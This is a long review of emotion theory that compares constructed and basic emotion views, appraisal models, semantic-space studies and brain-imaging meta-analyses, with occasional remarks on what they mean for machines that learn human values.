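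Constructed emotion theorists take their view of emotion categories from Darwin. Before him, naturalists tended to think of a species as a fixed type, with individuals as more or less imperfect copies. Darwin treated a species as a population of varied individuals whose differences matter because some suit the local conditions better than others. The biologist Ernst Mayr later called this "population thinking". On this view, the average summarizes the population but may describe none of its members, just as no American household contained the 2020 average of 2.53 people.

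The same could be true of an average angry face, or of an average pattern of brain activity during fear. A computer can learn a pattern that distinguishes fear from anger across a group of volunteers even if that pattern appears in none of them. So success at sorting brain scans by emotion does not show that fear has a fingerprint. An average can still be informative without describing anyone, as the 2.53 is for a housing planner. If a pattern learned from some people reliably identified fear in other people, constructionists would still have to explain why it worked.

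Animal research supports the idea that "fear" covers a varied population. Barrett and Lida point out that rodents avoid the site of an uncertain threat when they can move around a test chamber, and freeze when they cannot. When the threat is certain and they cannot escape, they kick bedding at it or jump on it and bite. Different circuits support these behaviours, and even defensive attack depends on different circuits for a cat and a dominant rat. This counts against a single fear program, but not against a set of narrower ones.

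Barrett and Lida add that different sets of neurons may produce the same instance of emotion on different occasions. Biologists call this degeneracy, and it is common elsewhere in biology. When researchers disable selected genes in animals, up to 30 per cent still show the trait those genes normally produce. A brain with several ways to produce an emotion would also cope better with injury.

Someone who accepts all this will probably still ask what makes every case of fear a case of fear. Barrett and Lida reply that the question makes no sense in their theory, because what unites the instances depends on who is grouping them and for what purpose. A scientist may see a frozen fly, a fleeing rat and a gasping human as three animals protecting themselves from a threat, but that likeness exists in the scientist's brain and perhaps not in the fly's. This answer is consistent, but it raises a difficulty.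 Barrett and Lida themselves expect the functions of fear to vary less than its physical features. If nearly all cases turned out to involve protection from harm, the category would have something close to an essence, though it would be a shared function rather than a shared facial expression or brain circuit.

### What words and culture contribute

Constructionists think children learn what anger is largely from words, because its instances have no face or feeling in common. Frye and Lindquist quote the psychologist William Hunt, who concluded in 1941 that the only universal element in an emotional situation was the term people used to report it. A girl hears "angry" when her father shouts at another driver, when her sister goes silent at dinner and when a toddler cries over a stolen toy. The repeated word is a hint that these events have something in common, and she works out what it is.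 Even young infants use words this way to learn categories.

Children seem to begin with broad categories. Russell reports in his 2015 article that a typical young three-year-old uses one word, usually "angry", for the standard faces of fear, anger, sadness and disgust. Older children split the category, for instance into feeling bad because of a loss and feeling bad because somebody was hostile. Barrett and Lida cite research in which children learned new emotional meanings for facial movements in as little as 12 minutes. Basic emotion theorists could answer that children may have separate emotions long before they can name them, and the labelling studies do not rule that out.

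One generation passes its emotion concepts to the next through such learning. Barrett and Lida compare this to how babies are born able to learn any language's sounds, and experience tunes their brains to the ones around them. Lindquist describes emotion concepts as tools that spread because they helped people in groups predict common situations and respond well. This would explain why some concepts are local and others are widespread, since people everywhere lose companions and face rivals.

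Lindquist argues that anger is widespread but its content differs between cultures. Americans associate it with blocked goals, broken norms and violations of their property or independence, and with asserting themselves in response. In Japan people associate it with a breach in a relationship and a wish to repair it. Researchers have found a link between anger and inflammation in the United States but not in Japan. Lindquist suggests that American bodies may be preparing for a fight and possible injury, but differences in diet, health or how people report anger could also explain the finding. The Hadza, a small-scale society in Tanzania, describe emotions mainly as brief bodily events, such as pain, tension or heat, connected with an immediate need like avoiding an elephant.

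For a machine that learns values, the Japanese and American cases matter more than the name of the emotion. The household robot could correctly identify anger in both countries but still draw the wrong conclusion in one of them and return the papers to the desk when the person wanted an apology.

### Common misreadings

In this theory, constructed emotions are real, though people sometimes take "constructed" to mean "unreal". Barrett (2014), in *The Conceptual Act Theory*, holds that changes in the body and the surroundings become real as emotion when someone categorizes them with emotion concepts. Similarly, a dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet. The weed is real, but the plant's chemistry doesn't make it a weed without a gardener who categorizes it as one. Barrett and Lida call this relational realism, meaning that emotions exist in the relations between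 brains, bodies and the world.

A concept, in Barrett's sense, includes plans for the heart, lungs and muscles, so the theory doesn't reduce emotions to words. The man on the ledge can step back without saying or thinking "fear". Barrett and Lida hold that all animals' brains form categories to guide action. They think human brains can form more abstract categories, and that words help people learn and share them.

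The theory of constructed emotion covers bodily responses as well as conscious feelings. In the ledge example, one prediction both speeds up the man's heart and produces his feeling of fear, so constructionists do not treat the bodily response as a separate emotion for another theory to explain. Limiting the theory to conscious feelings is another misreading, and it underlies the division of labour between theories that *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* rejects and *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) still defends.

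The theory's origins in core affect have also caused confusion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2024) describes the theory as built on a model in which all emotions reduce to valence and arousal. Barrett and Lida regard both as necessary features of an emotion, but not sufficient ones. Fear and anger can be equally unpleasant and agitated, but they differ in the rest of the concept, including the person's goals and what the person is preparing to do.

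### Whether any result could refute it

A theory that predicts variation risks fitting any result. Whether angry people scowl or smile, its defenders can say that the expression suited the situation. Barrett and Lida add to this worry when they write that the existing evidence, including findings that support basic emotions, is consistent with their view and mostly predicted by it. A result supports a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. They also argue that most published studies cannot test their hypotheses rigorously, because the studies were designed to look for fixed types, and that some of the necessary tools do not exist yet. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data* similarly notes that scientists know too little about how brain computations produce mental events to examine the construction of emotions directly.

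Barrett and Lida ask in return how much variation basic emotion theory could accommodate before it was refuted. The question is fair, but it does not make constructionism any easier to test.

A better reply starts from their claim that the variation is structured, with limits set by the body and the environment. The claim is about P(S | E, c), the probability of a signal given an emotion and its context, and it could fail in two ways. Researchers might find that angry people respond in much the same way whatever the context, in which case basic emotion theory would be right. Or they might record a person's goal, past experience and surroundings in detail and find the responses no easier to predict, in which case the variation would be noise that the theory had failed to explain. For a fair test, researchers must say which features of the context matter before they look at the responses. Otherwise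 they can always blame a feature that nobody measured, just as a basic emotion theorist can always blame a display rule.

At least one constructionist prediction of this kind has failed. Russell predicted that observers would rely more on a person's face than on the situation to judge whether the person felt good or bad. Experiments, including some of his own, showed that the situation mattered more, and he said he had been wrong. This did little to weaken his position, however, because a larger role for context suits constructionism in general.

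The theory predicts that fear on a ledge and fear of rejection will produce different patterns of brain activity, and that a pattern learned from one will be poor at identifying the other unless the situations make similar demands. Finding the single pattern for fear that basic emotion theory predicts would be strong evidence against the theory of constructed emotion, provided that valence and arousal could not explain the pattern. Finding a different pattern in each study would fit the theory, but inconsistent methods could produce the same result, so constructionists also need to show that the patterns vary with the situations.

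If the theory is right, brain damage should rarely remove one emotion and leave everything else intact. Damage to the systems that predict and regulate the body should disturb many emotions at once, along with memory and perception. Losing concepts should make emotions less distinct, which researchers can test in people with semantic dementia, who gradually lose the meanings of words. A patient who still feels fear after damage to a supposed fear centre is only weak evidence for the theory, since degeneracy, the ability of different brain circuits to produce the same emotion, is one of several possible explanations. The selective loss of fear that basic emotion theory predicts would be strong evidence against constructionism, particularly if the patient could still learn normally.

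Constructionists expect angry people to scowl only some of the time, and people who are not angry to scowl fairly often. They also expect a person's angry expression to vary with what the anger is for. Evidence that people across everyday situations usually scowled when they were angry and rarely scowled otherwise would refute this, particularly if knowing the situation did little to improve predictions.

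Constructionists predict that emotions will differ where upbringing and common situations differ, and that immigrants' emotions will shift towards those of their new country. Finding something like anger in every society would not refute the theory, because every society has conflicts from which people could learn the concept. The most damaging discovery would be a full set of coordinated responses, specific to fear or anger, in people who had no opportunity to learn the concept, such as very young infants.

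## Positions between the two

Ekman thinks an appraisal triggers a program the person already has, while Barrett thinks it is one aspect of an emotion that the brain is building. Other psychologists think appraisal largely determines the emotion, so that anyone who knew exactly how a person had evaluated an event could predict which emotion would follow.

### Appraisal theory

Two people can lose the same job, and one is angry while the other is relieved. The psychologist Magda Arnold argued in 1960 that such differences come from how people evaluate what happens to them, and Richard Lazarus and others developed the idea into appraisal theory. Theorists disagree about the exact list of evaluations, but most lists include:

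- whether the person expected the event
- whether it helps or harms something the person wants
- who or what caused it
- how certain the outcome is
- whether the person can do anything about it
- whether it fits the person's standards

Suppose a woman cannot find a contract on her desk. She will probably be sad if she thinks it has gone for good through nobody's fault, angry if she thinks a colleague took it, and guilty if she thinks she threw it out herself. If she thinks it may still turn up before her meeting, she will be anxious. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version of appraisal theory, each of these judgements also changes the face and body a little, so angry people need not share one complete expression. Appraisal theorists keep Ekman's idea that certain kinds of event lead to certain emotions, but many of them don't assume a stored program for each emotion.

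Computer scientists have made particular use of the OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. It sorts emotions by whether the person is reacting to an event, an action or an object. People judge events by their goals, actions (their own or other people's) by their standards, and objects by their tastes. The model further divides reactions to events by whom the event affects and whether it has happened yet. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of a bad event, and relief is pleasure when that event fails to happen. Pity is displeasure at another person's misfortune, and gloating is pleasure at it. A few of the model's 22 types of emotion combine others. Anger, for example, combines distress at an event with reproach for the action that caused it, and gratitude combines joy with admiration.

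In this model, anger is more informative than a bad mood. If the woman is angry that the household robot moved her papers, she wanted them left where they were and thinks the robot should not have touched them. If a draught had scattered them, she would have been distressed with nobody to reproach, and the robot would have learned only about her goal. This is why models that infer what people want from their reactions often start from appraisals.

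Researchers disagree about whether appraisal theory is compatible with the view that emotions are constructed. *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space* likens appraisal theory to basic emotion theory, because in both a trigger starts a chain of reactions specific to one emotion. *Experiments on real-life emotions challenge Ekman's model* places the OCC appraisal model among theories of discrete, innate emotions. But in a 2013 article, Barrett counts the same model as one of three constructionist approaches, alongside her own.

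Barrett's classification suits the OCC model better. Ortony, Clore and Collins set out the conditions under which someone is angry, and those conditions could hold whether or not anger has its own brain circuit. Constructionists instead reject theories in which appraisal is a separate step that comes before the emotion and causes it. They can still accept that an angry person usually experiences an event as harmful and as somebody's fault, so they can use the list of appraisals to describe what the event means to that person.

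For a machine that learns values, the order of events in the brain matters less than how reliably appraisals and emotions are linked. Much of the evidence for this link comes from studies in which people recall an emotional event and describe how they saw it at the time. People recalling anger, for example, may answer partly from their general idea of what anger is like, so these studies are weak evidence that the judgements people reported produced their anger.

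### Many emotions without firm boundaries

If a few general evaluations determine which emotion people feel, ratings of those evaluations should be enough to predict the emotion people report. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner tested something close to this in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They collected 2,185 short videos by searching the web for material related to 34 emotions, including amusement, awe, horror and nostalgia, and 853 Americans each watched some of them. One group chose which of the 34 emotions they had felt. Another rated the videos on 14 general scales, such as valence, arousal, safety and effort, and a third picked words from a list of 600. For three quarters of the videos, viewers agreed on at least one emotion more than chance would explain. Agreement averaged 54 per cent, compared with the 27 per cent that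 random choices would have produced.

Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, separate three questions: how many kinds of emotional experience there are, whether they form clusters or blend into one another, and which concepts describe them best. They call the resulting map of emotions a semantic space.

To count the kinds of emotion, they looked for patterns in viewers' answers that appeared reliably in separate halves of the data. Awe, for example, is its own kind if viewers consistently report it for certain videos and their use of other emotion words does not account for this. There were at least 27 such patterns, whereas most existing lists had 10 to 15 emotions. The emotions did not form neat clusters, and some videos fell between fear and disgust, for instance. The emotion words accounted for most of the information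 in the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the variation in the words unexplained.

Cowen and Keltner keep the basic emotion theorists' view that specific categories such as awe and disgust matter in their own right, but drop Ekman's short list of emotions and the firm boundaries between them. Their results are evidence against the idea that a few general scales can capture everything people feel, but weaker evidence against Barrett, who regards valence and arousal as only part of an emotion.

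Barrett and three engineers published a comment on the study. They praised its large pool of videos, since most experiments show everyone the same few stimuli. They objected mainly that viewers had to answer in the researchers' 34 words. They thought the analysis therefore measured how well the answers fitted those categories and could not test whether the categories existed. They added that averaging across viewers hides differences between people. Even a correct label leaves a lot out, because knowing that someone is angry does not tell you whether she is about to attack or feels defeated.

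Cowen and Keltner replied that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. Barrett's group had recommended a standard alternative that keeps only dimensions shared by several words, which would discard a category like awe if viewers used that word differently from every other word. They also objected to Barrett's description of their results as 27 clusters, because they had found 27 dimensions, with people's experiences spread unevenly along them.

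Both sides are partly right. The method could have found only five dimensions, so the number 27 reflects more than the researchers' assumptions. But it could not have found more than 34, or any emotion missing from the list, and the researchers had chosen the videos to match the words. The same limits apply to *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later study in North America, Europe and Japan that used the same videos and a translation of the same 34 words. Agreement between countries in such a study does not show that Japanese viewers would have divided up their experience this way without the list.

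Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett, reanalysed the 2017 data in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). They looked for clusters in viewers' choices among the 34 words and found no clear way to reduce the words to fewer categories. One standard test suggested five, while others suggested more or no reduction. When they grouped videos by the 14 general scales alone, they got three clusters, one of which mixed awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. Yet a program trained on the emotion labels could use the same scales to pick the right one of nine emotions 47 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

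The scales therefore contain information about emotions but do not by themselves divide into emotion categories. This is a problem for the view that emotions are sharply separate, but much less of a problem for Cowen and Keltner, who had already reported gradients. Azari and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of search could miss real categories if the measurements were too sparse or noisy.

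Even the number of dimensions depends on how researchers count. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which two of them collected ratings of the same videos on 28 scales and found only three dimensions, including valence and arousal. They wanted the few dimensions that explained most of the variation in the ratings, whereas Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that viewers reported reliably, however little variation it explained.

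A dimension that explains little of the variation can still matter for learning values, if it separates anger over the missing contract from guilt.

Lin and colleagues warn that many studies confuse what people feel with their ideas about emotions. Someone who watches a sunset may choose "awe" because it seems the right word for sunsets. Viewers who had all learned the same concept of awe would agree about the videos whether or not awe is inherited. Cowen argues in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* that such categories extend beyond one culture, citing a study in which people in the United States and China associated the same pieces of music with 13 emotions. He has a commercial stake in the theory because he founded Hume AI, which trains algorithms to interpret faces and voices. He and Keltner also took part in a later study that used the same 2,185 videos but included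 brain imaging, so it does not rely on reports alone.

### Innate behaviours and learned concepts

Cowen complains that emotion researchers often begin by refuting the view that emotional behaviour is completely consistent across cultures, or that it is completely variable, when everyone accepts that it is partly both. Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint about Barrett and Ekman, the two best-known opponents, in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* (2023). His post is mostly a review of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, and he notes that it does not discuss AI safety.

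According to Byrnes, Barrett and Ekman are each attacking a different extreme position. Barrett attacks the view that everyday concepts such as anger correspond one to one with innate programs. Ekman attacks the view that facial expressions are purely social conventions, with nothing in common across cultures. To refute the first view, researchers only have to show that expressions match situations less than perfectly, and to refute the second, they only have to show that the match is better than chance. The truth lies in between, so both camps can study a remote community and find evidence against the view they oppose.

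Their methods suit these different aims. In the kind of test Ekman used with the Fore, a researcher tells people stories about an emotion and asks them to choose the matching photograph. If they do better than chance, expressions cannot be arbitrary, but the stories may have taught them the category the researcher wants to test. Barrett's group asked the Himba, a people of southern Africa, to sort photographs of faces into piles. If people do not make six piles for Ekman's six emotions, then not everyone finds those categories an obvious way to divide up faces. But they might still smile and scowl in much the same situations as anyone else, and find other features of the photographs more interesting.

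Byrnes thinks that groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, beneath the cortex, run innate behaviours such as laughing, vomiting and the Duchenne smile, which also tightens the muscles around the eyes. But he thinks people learn emotion concepts such as "anger" and store them in the cortex. This division resembles the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's distinction between survival circuits and conscious fear.

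Byrnes keeps Ekman's belief in inheritance but gives up much of his list. He considers laughing an innate behaviour but not an emotion, and people also laugh when they are nervous. In the discussion below the post, he agrees that the various kinds of fear do not really form a family. He also accepts Barrett's idea that emotion concepts are learned but, unlike her, does not deny emotions to animals that lack those concepts. In his view, "that dog is angry" can be a true statement about the dog's hormones and brainstem, whether or not the dog understands anger.

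Byrnes points out that blind babies sometimes smile in fitting situations without coaching, and that Barrett herself accepts vomiting, freezing, running and fainting as innate. He sees no clear reason for her to exclude laughing or smiling. But even if smiling is universal, an observer could infer little about the cause of a particular smile. Someone looking at her new curtains might smile at a pleasant memory, which would mislead a machine trying to learn what she thinks of them.

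Byrnes compares emotional behaviours and emotion concepts to hands and the words for hands. One Amazonian language has a word for the bump at the base of the thumb. Few English speakers know the English term, but they all have the bump. The comparison is imperfect, as Byrnes recognizes, because learning a word does not change anyone's thumb, whereas people who learn that the bereaved become sleepy may become sleepy when somebody dies. In his model, the cortex learns from innate behaviours what to expect, and those expectations in turn influence the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a person may cry partly because her brain has learned to expect crying. The more influence expectations have, the closer his view comes to Barrett's.

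Barrett complained that Byrnes had caricatured the view she argues against. She rejects some weaker positions as well as the extreme one. Byrnes added her complaint to his post and wrote that it did not affect anything else, but it weakens his argument that the two sides hardly disagree. Ekman held that every instance of anger contains the same theme, which is a much stronger claim than a better-than-chance link between anger and the face. His claim leaves room for variation, and Barrett still rejects it. Both extremes would be wrong whether 30 or 80 per cent of angry people scowled, but a scowl would be far better evidence of anger if 80 per cent did.

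### A division of labour

Van Heijst and colleagues propose reconciling the two theories using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for, and how it evolved. They argue that basic emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while constructionists mainly ask what mechanism produces feelings.

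The proposal depends on defining an emotion as a response in which the body regulates itself to cope with an outside event and survive, and a feeling as the mind's representation of the bodily changes. One can occur without the other, as in an experiment where people saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds before a neutral face replaced them. The viewers were not aware of the emotional faces, but their facial muscles reacted differently to the happy and angry ones. Basic emotion theorists could therefore be right about the body's responses while constructionists were right about what people make of them. Basic emotion theorists would give up little, since Ekman had left feelings off his list, but constructionists would have to stop offering a rival explanation of the bodily responses.

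In 2025 Barrett and 15 colleagues rejected this compromise. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* attributes three misleading simplifications to the split between physical states and subjective feelings. It also describes the two theories as irreconcilable because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

In their reply, van Heijst and colleagues decline to argue about which theory is right, because they think that argument keeps researchers divided. They suggest studying particular movements across species. For example, several primates, including humans, draw back their lips to appease an aggressor. People smile when they feel many different things, so a smile does not always mean happiness, but a smile at an aggressor seems to have a consistent function. Van Heijst and colleagues also compare the dispute to one in evolutionary biology, where some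 researchers have extended the standard theory to give development a larger role without abandoning natural selection.

Studying smiles this way is sensible, but it does not answer the objection. When the man on the ledge feels his heart race, basic emotion theorists and constructionists disagree about why. Calling the heartbeat "emotion" and the experience "feeling" does not resolve that disagreement. Van Heijst and colleagues themselves found that most research in both camps concerns mechanisms. A theory about how fear evolved also has consequences for how it works, because if natural selection produced a fear program, researchers should be able to find it.

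The definitions also presuppose an answer to whether conscious experience is central to emotion or a by-product, a question on which researchers still disagree, as Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett note in a 2019 dialogue. Agreement about function doesn't help much either. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, Barrett (2017) argues that defining emotions by what they do cannot rescue the view that each is a distinct natural kind.

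Separating responses from feelings does not settle the dispute, but it lets researchers stop arguing over which of them deserves the name "emotion" and ask the more useful question of how the responses are organized. The responses might fall into kinds that match fear and anger, as Ekman thought, or into narrower kinds such as freezing and fleeing, as Byrnes's view suggests. Or they might vary so much with the situation that no such grouping holds, which would favour Barrett.

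## Whether emotion categories have their own brain patterns

If fear has its own circuit, a brain scanner might detect it when people are afraid. Most researchers have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of how active each part of the brain is. Others have used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. In a typical experiment, volunteers look at frightening pictures and dull ones, and the researchers subtract the scans for the dull pictures from the scans for the frightening ones. Many of these experiments had only ten or twenty volunteers, and their results often disagree, so researchers have tried to settle the question by pooling the results.

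### One region for each emotion

The simplest hypothesis is that each emotion has its own brain region. The usual candidate for fear was the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe. For disgust it was the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps people sense their bodies. For anger it was the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and for sadness it was part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, tested these pairings using 91 studies published from 1993 to 2007. They reasoned that a region specific to fear should become more active whenever people are afraid, but not during other emotions.

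None of the four regions met that standard. The amygdala responded more consistently when people saw or heard someone else's fear than when they saw or heard other emotions. But when people were afraid themselves, its activity was no more consistent than chance would predict. Among felt emotions, it was most closely linked to disgust. Lindquist and colleagues think the amygdala responds to anything new, uncertain or important. That would include both frightened faces and disgusting photographs, since most people rarely see either. They also cite experiments in which amygdala activity fell while people prepared to give a speech, which many people dread.

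Activity in the insula was associated with anger as well as disgust. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex was associated mainly with disgust, though one of the three analyses linked the left side to feeling angry. Activity in the anterior cingulate was not specifically associated with sadness. Every region that was active in one emotion was also active in at least one other.

Two years earlier, in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, Vytal and Hamann (2010) had analyzed 83 studies, many of them the same ones, and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared five emotions two at a time and found that brain activity distinguished all ten pairs. Fear was marked by activity in the amygdala, disgust by activity in the insula and adjacent frontal cortex, and anger by activity in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. The largest area of activity for sadness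 was near the midline of the frontal lobes, and for happiness it was in the right temporal lobe.

The two analyses differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Vytal and Hamann asked whether each emotion's map differed from the others, whereas Lindquist and colleagues asked whether any region served one emotion alone. The amygdala can be more involved in fear than in anger without serving fear alone, and Vytal and Hamann also found activity in the left amygdala during anger and disgust. Celeghin and colleagues, who defend basic emotions, agree that the two analyses found much the same thing. They think the constructionists disproved a claim that basic emotion theorists do not need to make.

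In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, Lindquist and colleagues also object that Vytal and Hamann's technique did not allow for one study reporting several points of activity close together. One study of sadness listed 15 points and another listed six, so without a correction the first would count more than twice as much. Vytal and Hamann also combined studies of people feeling an emotion with studies of people looking at emotional faces, to find what all aspects of an emotion have in common. But a photograph of a frightened person may not frighten the viewer, so a region that helps people read faces could look like part of a fear circuit.

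On the other hand, Vytal and Hamann showed that a coarse map can hide real differences. An earlier team had divided the brain into eight sectors and could not tell happiness from sadness. Vytal and Hamann reanalysed the same studies at a finer scale and were able to distinguish the two.

### Patterns across the whole brain

Different emotions involve many of the same brain regions, but they might differ in the pattern of activity across those regions. Similarly, French uses every letter that English does, yet a program can tell the two languages apart by how often each letter occurs.

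Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, looked for such patterns in 148 studies with 2,159 participants. For each of five emotions, their statistical model estimated where activity tended to occur, which locations tended to be active together, and how much the studies varied. They then left out one study at a time, gave the model the locations of activity from that study, and used Bayes' rule to find the most likely emotion:

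P(E | F) ∝ P(F | E)

F is the set of locations and E is the emotion. The formula has no term for how common each emotion is because Wager and colleagues treated all five as equally likely beforehand.

The model picked the right emotion 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Reliability and specificity mean the same here as they did for the scowl, with brain activity as the signal:

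| Emotion | Reliability | Specificity | How often the label was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 86% | 80% | 63% |
| Disgust | 76% | 94% | 74% |
| Sadness | 65% | 94% | 67% |
| Happiness | 59% | 91% | 62% |
| Anger | 43% | 99% | 89% |

The model used the label "fear" freely and "anger" sparingly, so it found most of the fear studies but also mistook many others for fear. The gap between 86 and 43 per cent therefore does not show that fear is the more uniform emotion. Wager and colleagues add that researchers tend to use a few similar methods to frighten people but many different ones to make them angry.

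The last column also depends on how common each emotion was among the studies. Fear accounted for about a quarter of them. If only one case in twenty were fear, with the same reliability and specificity, the label "fear" would be right less than a fifth of the time. The household robot faces the same problem of reverse inference when it interprets a scowl.

The model might have distinguished between experimental methods instead of emotions. Researchers had used pictures in 90 per cent of the fear studies but only half of the sadness studies, and had asked people to recall events in 2 per cent of the fear studies and 23 per cent of the sadness studies. Looking at a snake and remembering a funeral would produce different brain activity whatever the person felt. But when Wager and colleagues controlled for how each study had produced the emotion, average accuracy fell only to 61 per cent, so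 the differences in method cannot fully explain the model's accuracy.

Still, the type of stimulus alone, such as faces, films or words, predicted the emotion 32 per cent of the time. Two standard classification methods did little better with the brain data, at 33 and 35 per cent. The high figure therefore depends a good deal on one particular model, and it would be more convincing if a different method had matched it.

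### Why both camps can claim the result

Basic emotion theorists can point out that Wager and colleagues found a distinct pattern for each emotion, across many laboratories and several ways of producing it. The model could not simply have been detecting how pleasant the emotion was, because attempts to sort the studies into positive and negative emotions largely failed. In the cortex, happiness resembled disgust, while disgust and fear, both unpleasant and high in arousal, looked very different. These data give little support to a constructionist explanation of the patterns based on valence and arousal alone.

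Wager and colleagues, who include Barrett, nevertheless take their results as evidence against basic emotion theory. The patterns spanned networks that also serve attention, memory, movement and the regulation of the body, and no single network was enough to identify an emotion. Some of the cortical areas involved may have no direct counterpart in other primates. These findings count against the view that each emotion has a separate, inherited circuit, mostly below the cortex, but they are consistent with the view of Celeghin and colleagues, who expect emotions to share parts of the brain and differ in how those parts work together.

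It is also weak evidence against Panksepp's theory, because his seven systems run through small, deep structures, including parts of the brainstem, where the scans in these studies were weakest. Wager and colleagues say the brainstem is probably much more important for emotion than their results suggest. They also could not examine small groups of cells, so two neighboring circuits would have looked like one region.

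The two sides disagree most about what such a pattern is. Wager and colleagues describe theirs as the average of a varied population, which is how constructionists think of emotion categories in general.

A pattern can identify an emotion without appearing in any one case of it. Suppose that each of 20 brain areas has a 60 per cent chance of being active in an episode of fear and a 40 per cent chance in an episode of anger, independently of the others. A computer that answers "fear" if more than ten areas are active and "anger" if fewer than ten are, and guesses at random if exactly ten are, will be right about 81 per cent of the time. The average map of fear will show more activity in all 20 areas than the average map of anger, but all 20 will be active together in only about one episode of fear in 27,000.

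Wager and colleagues could not check how often their patterns occurred in full, because each study's results were averaged across its volunteers.

Both sides still have to explain why some brain areas are more likely to be active in fear than in anger. A basic emotion theorist can say that an inherited program runs a little differently each time, while a constructionist can say that frightening experiments make similar demands on participants, such as watching a threat closely. Researchers can decide between these explanations by testing whether a pattern learned in one kind of situation also identifies the emotion in another.

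In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) asked method actors to make themselves feel nine emotions, including anger, envy, lust, pride and shame, while lying in a scanner. A computer could identify an actor's emotion well above chance, whether it had learned from the same actor's other attempts or only from other actors. It could still do so when the researchers produced the emotions in a quite different way. This is better evidence for basic emotion theory than success within a single task, because the pattern had to carry over to new circumstances.

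But Kassam and colleagues also found four dimensions underlying the patterns: valence, arousal, how social the emotion was, and lust. Pride and disgust differ in valence and in how social they are, so a computer could tell them apart without finding anything specific to pride. A harder test would be to train a computer to distinguish fear from anger using threats of injury, then test it on new people facing rejection or an insult. The episodes of fear and anger would need to be equally unpleasant and agitated.

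Researchers would also need to find the same patterns across studies. Azari and colleagues compared five analyses from this period, including those by Kassam's and Wager's teams, and noted that the pattern for a given emotion differed from one analysis to the next. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the teams also used different methods to produce the emotions and prepare the scan data, and some samples were very small, such as the ten actors in Kassam and colleagues' study.

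A pattern of this kind would justify a machine that learns values in using "fear" as a label that carries some information, but not in assuming that two frightened people are in the same state or want the same thing.

### Sorting brain activity without labels

The classifiers described so far were all supervised, meaning that researchers trained them on examples already labeled "fear" or "anger" and they learned whatever separated the two. An unsupervised analysis uses no labels and groups the examples by their overall similarity. Barrett's group recommends unsupervised analysis because a supervised one can only confirm or reject the categories that researchers put in.

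An unsupervised analysis may group data by the most obvious similarities, even if they have nothing to do with the question. Someone who sorted a library without opening the books might group them by size, mixing cookbooks with novels, but it would be wrong to conclude that cookbooks and novels don't differ.

Azari and colleagues tried both methods on scans of 16 people who listened to 180 short scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness or fear, with 60 for each emotion. With labels, a computer picked the right emotion 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. It was trained on each person's scans separately, so this result does not show whether people share a pattern. Without labels, the clusters mixed all three emotions, although the same method recovered clear categories from artificial scans.

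In half of the volunteers, however, the unsupervised analysis put every scan into a single cluster. This result doesn't support the rich, varied emotions that constructionists expect any more than it supports three basic ones. The supervised analysis shows that the scans contained some information about the labels, but the scans varied more in other ways.

A larger dispute concerns the brain-imaging study that used Cowen and Keltner's videos. In 2020 Horikawa and colleagues scanned five people while each watched 2,196 short silent clips over eight sessions. Most experiments use only a handful of clips for each emotion, so this one gave an unusually detailed record of how one person's brain responds to many different cases. The researchers compared the scans with other viewers' average ratings of the clips on 34 emotions.

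Horikawa and colleagues made this comparison in three ways. They predicted the ratings from each person's brain activity, predicted the brain activity from the ratings, and clustered each person's scans to see whether the clusters matched the ratings. They reported that brain activity was more closely related to the emotion categories than to general scales such as valence and arousal.

Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, repeated only the third comparison. They argued that Horikawa and colleagues had designed it in a way that assumed the answer. Before clustering, Horikawa's team had kept only the parts of the brain whose activity the ratings predicted best. They had also set the number of clusters at 27 for everyone, because Cowen and Keltner had found 27 kinds of emotion in viewers' reports. Westlin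 and colleagues used the whole brain and chose the number of clusters for each person based on the data.

Clustering each person's brain scans produced between 11 and 14 clusters. Repeated runs on the same person's scans gave similar clusters, so these were not just noise. But the clusters shared almost no information with the emotion ratings, scoring about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (each completely determines the other). Each cluster contained clips that viewers had associated with many different emotions.

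The clusters also differed between the five people, though the average overlap is poor evidence of this. On average, a cluster from one person and a cluster from another had about 7 per cent of their clips in common. The average would be only about 8 per cent even if two people each had 12 clusters that matched perfectly, because each cluster would have nothing in common with 11 of the other person's 12. The closest matches are more informative. Four of the first person's clusters had more than 40 per cent of their clips in common with clusters from two of the other people, while two people had no clusters that matched anyone's this well.

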